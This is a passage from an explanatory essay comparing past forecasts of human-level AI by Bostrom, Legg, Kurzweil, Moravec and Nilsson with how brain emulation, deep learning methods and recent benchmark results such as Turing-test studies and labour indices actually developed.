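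A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a map of a human brain would cost roughly $200 to $600 billion, so mapping one requires software that needs almost no human help. Labelling neurons may offer another way. A research organisation called E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour under the microscope, so that software can follow a neuron without relying on its shape alone. E11 Bio does this in tissue chemically swollen to many times its normal size, which lets ordinary light microscopes replace electron microscopes. But the labels depend on genetic engineering, which is much harder to use in people than in mice.

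AI has helped most with image processing, and Schons doubts that it will speed up the rest of the work as much. Tissue preparation can't go faster than the chemistry allows, surgeons and microscopists need years of practice, and a delay at any of dozens of steps holds up the ones that follow.

### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons gives dates for three sizes of brain, on the optimistic assumption of generous funding and no major setbacks:

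| Emulation | Optimistic date | Approximate cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult insect or larval fish | In three to eight years | $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | $1 billion | 10 to 20 years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher. With the longest delay, the human emulation would arrive near the end of the century. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said that a human emulation was likely a few decades away and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or a fish. The institute was describing the review that Schons led, and one of its scientists was a co-author, so its statement is not independent support.

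The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation looks low even by Schons's own figures. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, with proofreading almost fully automated, so the lower figure also requires much cheaper equipment. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. That would disappoint people who hope to be uploaded, but it would be enough for human-level AI.

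Computing now looks likely to be ready well before scanning and modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly sudden breakthrough was possible in that situation. Such a breakthrough could still happen, but researchers lack the recordings and learning rules they need, and work on them is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

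### Could the backstop have worked by 2050?

If programmers had found no other route to AI, copying the brain would probably not have produced it by 2050. Schons's optimistic date is just early enough, but he assumes funding that nobody has promised and a method of inferring the brain's activity from its structure that nobody has shown to work. The emulation would also have to be able to learn, and to run at a useful speed.

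The Uncertain Future's formula gives a rough estimate of the odds. Suppose someone in 2026 puts the chance that human-level AI is possible at 90%, the chance of enough hardware by 2050 at 95%, and the chance of enough brain knowledge by then at 10%. Their product is just under 9%. The 10% is a judgement, but a much higher figure is hard to defend when the optimistic schedule only just meets the date. Combining this result with the earlier example's 40% chance for other kinds of AI, and treating the two as independent, gives a total of about 45%. The backstop then adds about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 when its own chance was 30%.

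Even 5 points may be too many, because the two routes were never independent. Biologists spent about a decade mapping the worm's 302 neurons. Working by hand at the same pace, a team that size would have needed about 4,600 years to map the fly's 139,255 neurons. The fly map exists because machine learning worked, and the graphics chips that run brain models have improved largely because AI companies buy so many of them. If neural networks had never learned to recognise images, programmers would have failed and brain mappers would have lacked their best tool. The backstop is more plausible if neural networks had become good at images but never got much further. Mappers would then have had their software, and some of the money and talent that went into AI might have gone to them.

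Supporters of emulation now give a different reason for wanting it, which is that it might make AGI safer. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a workshop held in Berkeley in May 2024. The organisers noted that people had begun to expect AGI sooner, and asked whether researchers could speed up brain emulation enough to have software with human values in time to help. Schons began his research with a similar hope, but has become less sure of it because AI is developing so quickly.

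## Where the working algorithms came from

The methods behind current AI systems came from machine learning, so AI researchers did not need the fallback. The history of these methods is a good test of the forecasters' assumptions about software, and Bostrom and Legg both stated theirs specifically enough to check.

In 1997 Bostrom doubted that backpropagation would scale beyond a few thousand neurons, because training time tended to rise dramatically as networks grew. He hoped researchers would have the brain's own learning rules by about 2012. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle: "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." He expected little from cortex research for at least five years, but guessed that deep belief networks or one of several related methods would fill the cortex's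 role within ten.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. Training means finding weights that give small errors on a set of examples. Backpropagation works out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, and for each layer it crosses it multiplies by that layer's weight and by the slope of the unit's function:

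signal at an early layer = output error × (weight × slope) × (weight × slope) × …

The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with more examples.

Processing one example forwards and backwards takes about six operations per weight, so the computation per example grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Deep networks were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by weights and slopes at each layer. Units in the 1990s commonly used the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. With weights near 1, an error signal that crosses ten layers shrinks by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If the weights are large enough, the signal grows out of control instead.

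Bostrom's doubt fit what people had seen. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, a 2006 conference paper, says that until recently researchers had believed deep networks were too difficult to train. Deep networks generally did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Few people published this, because it was a negative result.

### 2006: one layer at a time

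Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got round the problem by training the layers separately. The first layer learned to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from its own activity. Its activity then served as the data for the second layer, and so on upwards. Each layer used the rule

change in weight = ε × (⟨v h⟩ on real data − ⟨v h⟩ on the reconstruction),

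where v and h are the states, 0 or 1, of the two units that the connection joins, ε is a small step size and the brackets mean an average. The connection gets stronger when both units are on together for a real image, and weaker when both are on together for the layer's own reconstruction. A final stage adjusted all the layers together.

The network misclassified 1.25% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not tailored to the task. That is about 25 fewer mistakes on a problem that was already easy. The result mattered because the network was deep and learned quickly. It had 1.7 million weights but only about 3,800 units, counting the pixels, so it was still within the size range where Bostrom thought backpropagation worked.

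Bostrom had suggested that Hebbian learning might scale better than backpropagation, and for a few years he seemed to be right. The first half of the 2006 rule is Hebbian, and the whole rule needs only information available at the connection itself. A version that soon became popular used backpropagation only at the end, to tune a network that already worked reasonably well. Hinton explains in his 2014 slides, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, that this last stage was easy because it only had to search near a good starting point. Most of the information in the finished weights came from the images, and the labels only adjusted it. In 2009 the same approach beat the best existing results on a set of spoken sentences, so it is easy to see why Legg put deep belief networks first on the list in his post that year.

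### 2012: backpropagation on its own

The layer-by-layer method did not lead for long. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning network had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and the team trained it by backpropagation from random starting weights.

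AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used units that pass a positive sum on unchanged. The slope of such a unit is 1 whenever it is active, so the error signal no longer shrinks by a factor of four or more at every layer. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Three years later, a team at Microsoft added connections that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The slope across the layer is then 1 plus the layer's own slope, which gives the error signal a direct path back. The team trained a 152-layer network this way, and large language models still use such connections.

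The 2012 network broke Bostrom's claim about scaling by a factor of more than a hundred. It also showed where he had gone wrong. The basic learning method already existed when his paper appeared in 1997. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train a similar, much smaller network in 1989. Researchers still lacked fast enough computers, enough labelled pictures and a few changes that look minor in hindsight. Bostrom guessed that the software principles would be ready in 2012, the year deep learning took off, but he deserves little credit for the match because he expected the principles to come from neuroscientists.

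Legg's forecast did better on image recognition. The two graphics cards had less computing power than the desktop PC he had described in 2009, so hardware was indeed no longer the main obstacle to that result. But the deep belief networks he had named soon fell out of favour.

### 2017: the transformer

Language was harder for these networks because the meaning of a word depends on others that may be far away. In the mid-2010s most researchers used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The error signal has to travel back through every word, which again involves a long chain of multiplications. Recurrent networks also make poor use of graphics chips because they must finish each word before starting the next.

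In 2017 a team of researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrence. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query by the key of every word in the passage to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. With Q, K and V as tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d as the length of a key, the formula is

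output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V.

In "the boy kicked the ball until it burst", the word "it" might draw much of its information from "ball". A thousand words need a million scores, one for each pair of words, but a graphics chip can compute them at the same time.

Transformers resemble the brain less than the networks they replaced did. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano points out in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (The Transmitter) that they have no internal dynamics and no sense of passing time, so a tag on each word gives its position. They also have no working memory, so they add each new word to the input and process the whole text again. Their attention operation multiplies one set of activities by another, which neurons could do only awkwardly. Bostrom had looked to the brain for the network's initial structure, but the design that worked suited existing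 chips.

### Predicting the next word

OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, combined the transformer with a simple training task. The network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, from the text before it. It assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

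Next-token prediction answered Bostrom's objection that only "certain well-defined specialized tasks" could supply the error for every output that backpropagation needs. The text supplies the error, so nobody has to label anything. Suppose the next word is "Ottawa", and the network gives 60% to "Ottawa" and 30% to "Toronto". The correction is the target minus the prediction, which is +0.4 for "Ottawa", −0.3 for "Toronto", and a small negative number for every other word. Bostrom's exception was correct, since next-token prediction is a well-defined specialised task, but he did not foresee how much a network could learn from one such task.

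Legg had predicted "hierarchical temporal generative models". The description fits large language models quite well, since they have many layers, process sequences and generate new ones, though none of the methods he listed led directly to them. The ten years he had allowed ended in 2019. The best public model that year, GPT-2, wrote fluent paragraphs but soon became incoherent, and was a poor substitute for a cortex. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Legg was roughly right about the kind of model, but his date was probably a few years too early.

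### Why text could stand in for a body

Bostrom expected a machine to use cameras, microphones and robot limbs to learn like a child. The early GPT models learned from text alone.

Training networks to predict text worked partly because people had already learned about the world through their bodies and written much of it down. Someone who has never held a glass can still learn from enough stories and accident reports that a glass dropped on a stone floor will probably break. To predict such passages well, a network has to learn many facts about glasses and floors. It also has to learn about people, since writers constantly describe what others want, believe and do next.

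Text is also much faster to learn from. A robot gathers experience in real time, while a data centre can process centuries of writing in weeks. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, over two thousand times as much language as the roughly 100 million words a child hears by early adolescence. This made up for learning far less from each sentence than a child does.

Bostrom had dismissed CYC and its hand-typed facts. Internet users typed in far more, for their own reasons and in no particular format, and systems could learn from it using the method he had doubted. These systems had the broad knowledge that CYC's builders wanted, and they learned from raw input, as Bostrom wanted.

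Training on text, however, supplied only part of what a child learns. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes current foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind most AI products, as having human-like language and reasoning without the ability to ground their concepts through action. They have not learned what happens when they act in the physical world. This is a small problem for Kurzweil's forecast, which rests on written conversation, but a large one for Moravec's, which requires a machine that can move about freely.

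### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how well backpropagation scaled. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the prediction error fell smoothly as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing used. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training, so ten times as much computing reduced the error by about 11%. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude.

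Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's researchers had recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger N. In 2022 a DeepMind team corrected this advice, finding that N and D should grow together. The team showed this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same amount of compute, Chinchilla beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times the weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

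| Network | Year | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network of Hinton and colleagues | 2006 | 1.7 million | 60,000 images |
| ImageNet winner | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million photographs |
| Original transformer, larger version | 2017 | 213 million | Up to 36 million pairs of sentences |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active per token) | 14.8 trillion tokens |

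Researchers used backpropagation from start to finish to train every network in the table after the first. Kaplan's team also found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of error. This finding is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom had written, and it is why companies were willing to pay for ever larger training runs.

The scaling results also count against Legg's statement about computing power. Training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23, operations. The PC in his post, at 10^13 operations per second, would have needed a thousand years, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2009 more than five years at its benchmark speed. Even with the complete recipe for GPT-3, nobody could have trained it in a reasonable time that year. Legg did write that more computing would help researchers hunt for algorithms and let them use less efficient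 ones, and both turned out to be true. But he treated hardware as nearly settled and algorithms as what was still missing, when the best algorithms only became good with far more hardware.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A model trained only to predict text tends to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately, and often wrongly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI published little about the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in some detail.

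DeepSeek's program gives the model a problem with a known answer and collects a group of attempts. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each score r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely, without showing the model how to reason. One version started from the base model without any worked examples, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The written steps also serve as the working memory that Buonomano says transformers lack, since the model reads them back as part of its input.

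Both forecasts have held up well. Bostrom had expected learning from reward to supplement other kinds of learning, and Legg had favored reinforcement learning because the brain uses it. However, Legg's evidence from the brain was for temporal-difference learning, which predicts rewards along the way. DeepSeek used a different form of reinforcement learning that only compares finished attempts.

The formula also shows why this step had to come late. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and next-token prediction provided one. Hinton had given much the same explanation for the success of his layer-by-layer method, in which the early training brought the network close to a good solution and the final stage only had to search nearby.

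### The case for neuroscience

DeepMind's founders included Legg and Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argue that AI owes more to brain science than its practitioners realise. They count psychology as neuroscience, which makes the claim easier to defend. They say neuroscience suggests new algorithms and can show that an existing algorithm is worth more effort because the brain uses something similar.

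Their history starts with the artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 as a model of real ones. In the 1980s a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to recognize backpropagation's importance for AI, while most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols. The design of convolutional networks, the type that won in 2012, drew on recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. Temporal-difference learning developed alongside research on how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the error that the algorithm computes. Peter Dayan, who helped make that connection, was supervising Legg when Legg wrote his 2009 post.

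Hassabis and colleagues also give examples from DeepMind, their own laboratory. Its program for playing Atari games stored its experiences and replayed them during training, an idea they trace directly to theories of how the hippocampus passes memories to the cortex. Another DeepMind method protects old skills by slowing changes to the weights that matter most for them, much as some synapses become harder to alter after learning.

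*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which supports this view, also answers the comparison with birds and aeroplanes. It replies that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and adds that aircraft designers are not trying to match birds, while many AI researchers are trying to match people. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because the goal of human-level performance defines what a machine must be able to do but not how it must do it.

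### The case against

Samuel Gershman went back to the original papers for *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas had mostly gone from AI to neuroscience. Gershman is a computational neuroscientist, so he has no obvious reason to play down his own field's influence.

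His best example is the convolutional network, which assumes that units at different places in an image are shifted copies of one another. This is false of the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded in the visual cortex. In their 1959 paper, cells differed in the shape and size of the area they responded to, and 36 of 45 responded to one eye only. Yet the false assumption made the networks practical, because it lets every position share the same weights. A 5 × 5 pixel detector needs 25 weights if all positions share them, while separate detectors at every position of a 200 × 200 pixel image would need a million.

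Temporal-difference learning has a similar history. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of how animals learn to associate signals with rewards, and in 1990 a better one that used temporal-difference learning. Both models drew on largely the same animal data, so Gershman argues that Sutton and Barto could have found the algorithm in 1981 if the data had pointed to it. They found it after years of working out what problem a reward-seeking learner has to solve. The dopamine results came later still, and *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* likewise calls them a productive convergence rather than a derivation.

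Even the artificial neuron is a doubtful case. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the McCulloch and Pitts framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. The framework could still have been an inspiration, but Cobb's criticism means that what AI took from the brain here was inaccurate.

Backpropagation is the hardest case for the view that the working algorithms came from the brain, because it trains nearly all current AI systems and the brain does not seem to use it. Hinton listed three obvious reasons to think the brain could not: cortical neurons send spikes instead of exact numbers, they would need to send two kinds of signal, and they do not have matching connections in both directions. He then tried to show how neurons might do something equivalent by using the rate of change of their activity to represent the error.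 So far this is a hypothesis about the brain that came from machine learning.

Gershman argues more broadly that copying from the brain is so hard because researchers can't find a principle in recordings without knowing what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge usually comes from another field. He suggests using neuroscience as a check. When engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find signs of it in the brain, the engineers have some reason to think their approach is promising. Hassabis and colleagues claim this as one of two benefits, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many ideas came from studying the brain.

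### What this means for the forecasts

Gershman has the stronger argument about the last twenty years, though Hassabis and colleagues have a reasonable one about the decades before. Researchers who stored knowledge in the strengths of connections between simple units were following the brain, and without that example they might have kept working with symbols for much longer. But AI had already taken this idea from the brain when Bostrom wrote in 1997. His backstop depended on later discoveries in neuroscience, and hardly any of those made since then are essential to a large language model.

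Attention is the most likely exception. Hassabis and colleagues say that research on how people direct attention to their memories inspired the mechanism that improved machine translation in 2014 and that the transformer later built on. Buonomano replies that most cognitive neuroscientists would not recognise it as attention, since it measures how strongly pairs of words are related and has nothing to do with expectation or will. The mechanism took its name and perhaps its first idea from psychology, but not its mathematics.

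Legg's scepticism about cortex research has therefore held up for longer than the five years he gave it. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a conversation published in 2022, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou said that neuroscience can give AI researchers "directional inspirations" about what to attempt, but that turning its findings into algorithms is difficult and often brings little return.

In July 2017, a month after the transformer paper appeared, Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" as researchers closed the gap between machine and human intelligence. They expected these ideas to help with intuitive physics, learning from few examples, transferring knowledge and planning. Since then, language models have improved a great deal at several of those abilities, mainly through more text, more computing power and reinforcement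 learning.

Researchers who work on both AI and neuroscience still disagree. Buonomano expects the two fields to go on diverging, and thinks AI may now have more to offer neuroscience than the reverse. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, agrees about the direction of influence and urges neuroscientists to test whether the brain uses principles established in machine learning, including attention and scaling laws. *Brain-AI convergence* finds brains and AI less different than Buonomano does, because the cortex and transformers both learn from prediction errors, and each uses the same machinery to understand and to generate. These views are partly compatible, because Buonomano is comparing mechanisms, and a brain and a transformer could both learn by prediction with very different parts.

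Those who still expect brain science to contribute to AI usually point to what systems don't learn from text. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* proposes adding actions, a more compositional structure and memory for particular events, and argues that these would also make AI systems safer and easier to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) asks researchers to study the many ways animals survive, as well as disembodied language and reasoning. He also warns neuroscientists that fitting artificial networks to ever larger brain datasets is no substitute for understanding how the brain works.

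## How today's systems measure up to the forecasters' definitions

Systems that learned mainly from text generally do well on the forecasters' tests of conversation and badly on tests that need a body, as their training would suggest. Results for paid work and general problem-solving are harder to interpret, because scores depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose and what software they used with the model.

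### Kurzweil's bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and Kapor later offered to double, triple or quadruple it, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet*.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets strict rules. In each trial, three judges each chat by text with a computer and three people, spending two hours with each of the four, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the people they interview. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

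A perfect imitation would have a good chance under these rules. Suppose the judges know that one candidate is a machine and can only guess which. Each judge then has a 3/4 chance of calling the computer human, and the chance that at least two of them do so is

3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32, or about 84%.

If the judges also rank at random, the computer has at least an even chance of passing the ranking test, because the two candidates with the highest median ranks always qualify. An imperfect imitation would be much less likely to pass, since two hours is long enough for the judges to find its faults. Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass.

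In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil disagreed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Judges who took models for people

Better evidence came a decade later from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models were given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it had the persona and in 36% when it did not. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, slightly more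 often than the much newer GPT-4o.

Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so something about its answers distinguished it from a person and made judges more likely to pick it. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges tended to treat typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that these traits were not the kinds of intelligence he thought Turing had in mind.

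Five minutes is also very little time for two conversations. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Participants judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games. The lower score may be due to the extra time or the different model, but the experiment changed both, so their effects can't be separated.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs much from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. Judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Their most common mistake was taking colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author, and only two of the 23 judgements made on that basis were correct.

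The model in the Finnish study also wrote its own persona from a short description of the experiment. Bergen had suggested that models could act human when told how, but might not be able to work out how on their own. The Finnish result weakens that suggestion.

The Finnish study included only 36 games, however. The judges' average score was 0.03 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36, so they may have had some ability to tell the model from the human, with too few games to detect it. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that the length of its own answer would not give it away.

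In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result. They followed Turing's 1950 instructions closely, with no time limit, and only one judge in 37 mistook the model for the human. This suggests that some positive findings depend on short tests. It doesn't show that a current model would fail a long one, because the study tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.

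| Experiment | Model | Length of game | Judges who took the model for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with persona | 30 to 100 minutes | 44% (16 of 36) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No limit | 3% (1 of 37) |

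None of these experiments would settle the bet, because its judges have much longer to ask questions and the committee that chooses them could pick people who know how language models fail. In the Finnish games, questions that probed for such failures produced more right answers than wrong ones, though there were only 24 of them. Still, Kurzweil now looks more likely to win than Kapor. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85% chance as of October 2025, on a question posted by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

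### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. A machine passes by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do new jobs, so a factory full of special-purpose machines would not count.

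Nobody has measured that share for a whole economy. The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, comes closest for work done at a computer. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software tools over many steps, attempts each project from start to finish. Three people compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the majority decides whether it is good enough. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

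The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out in 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about double the next-best model's score, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. At that rate the score doubles every three months. Some of the gain came from the newer models' stronger supporting software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 16.1% score predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

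By contrast, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the research organisation METR, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

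One model can do half of METR's 16-hour tasks, while Fable 5 fails five out of six freelance projects, most of them shorter. The models are different, but the main reason for the gap is probably the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a program can usually check the result. A client who commissions an animation or a set of architectural drawings has to judge them by eye, and one visible fault can make the whole job unacceptable.

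The index could overestimate or underestimate Nilsson's share. It leaves out nursing, cooking and plumbing, which would lower the figure, and routine office work, which could raise it because much of that work is easier than designing a building. Job losses are also a weak measure, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of American jobs. Nilsson's standard was most of the tasks that people do for pay, and AI is well short of it on any of these measures.

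### Moravec's robots

Moravec measured progress in robots. In his 1999 book *Robot* he described four generations, a decade apart, each with roughly thirty times the computing power of the one before:

| Due by | Comparable animal | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Varied chores, following a program |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learn from success and failure |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearse actions in a model of the world |
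| 2040 | Human | Reason abstractly |

Moravec's first generation of robots missed its date, and the second is also late. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, which include most homes. By Moravec's own figures, computing power is not the obstacle. His second generation needed 100,000 MIPS, or 10^11 operations per second, and a $999 graphics card can now do about a thousand times that at low precision.

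Self-driving cars are the exception. Stanford HAI reports that companies have deployed them on a mass scale, with promising early safety records. Driving is difficult, but roads have markings, rules and maps, and a car mainly has to avoid objects rather than pick up many different kinds, as a domestic robot must.

Robots cannot yet pass some other tests, or have not been shown to. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a robot should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Around 2010, the Foresight Institute's *AI* doubted that any existing robot could come close, but expected usable robots within a decade and skilful ones a decade after that. The first date has passed, and usable robots exist mainly in places designed for them. The organisers of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its $100,000 gold medal, which they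 reserved for a machine that passed a Turing test with a robotic body.

### Legg's proto-AGI

On the last day of 2011, Legg left his forecast for AGI unchanged and also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the deadline, researchers had trained separate systems with versions of most of these abilities. In 2022 DeepMind combined several of the abilities in Gato, a single network trained on about 600 tasks.

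| Ability | At the end of 2019 | Gato, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Networks that recognised objects in photographs | Wrote captions for images |
| Sound | Networks that transcribed speech | None |
| Movement | A robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube | Stacked blocks with a robot arm |
| Language | GPT-2, fluent for a few paragraphs | Simple conversation, often wrong |
| New problems | Very limited | Limited, usually after further training |

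Legg's forecast was about two and a half years early if Gato counts, and somewhat more if hearing is essential. That is good for an eight-year forecast, especially since few people in 2019 were trying to combine these abilities. But a system could satisfy the prediction while falling far short of AGI. Gato did most of its tasks worse than specialised programs, and the systems people now argue about did not develop directly from it.

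In an interview the same year, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He thought it would be within about five years once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one to another. At that point, he said, "we'll be getting close".

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, resembles part of that milestone. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score at release was about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves.

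The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, so it is the right score for comparing them. The higher score comes from a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. There is a reason to prefer the higher score when judging a complete AI system, since people also take notes. Neither score fully meets Legg's milestone, because the games are simple grids and the benchmark does not directly test whether learning one game helps with another. If the result did count, Legg's rule would put human-level AI at about 2031.

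### Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom set the highest standard by requiring a superintelligence to outperform the best people in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Computers passed the best humans at chess in 1997, but surpassing them in one field does not meet his definition.

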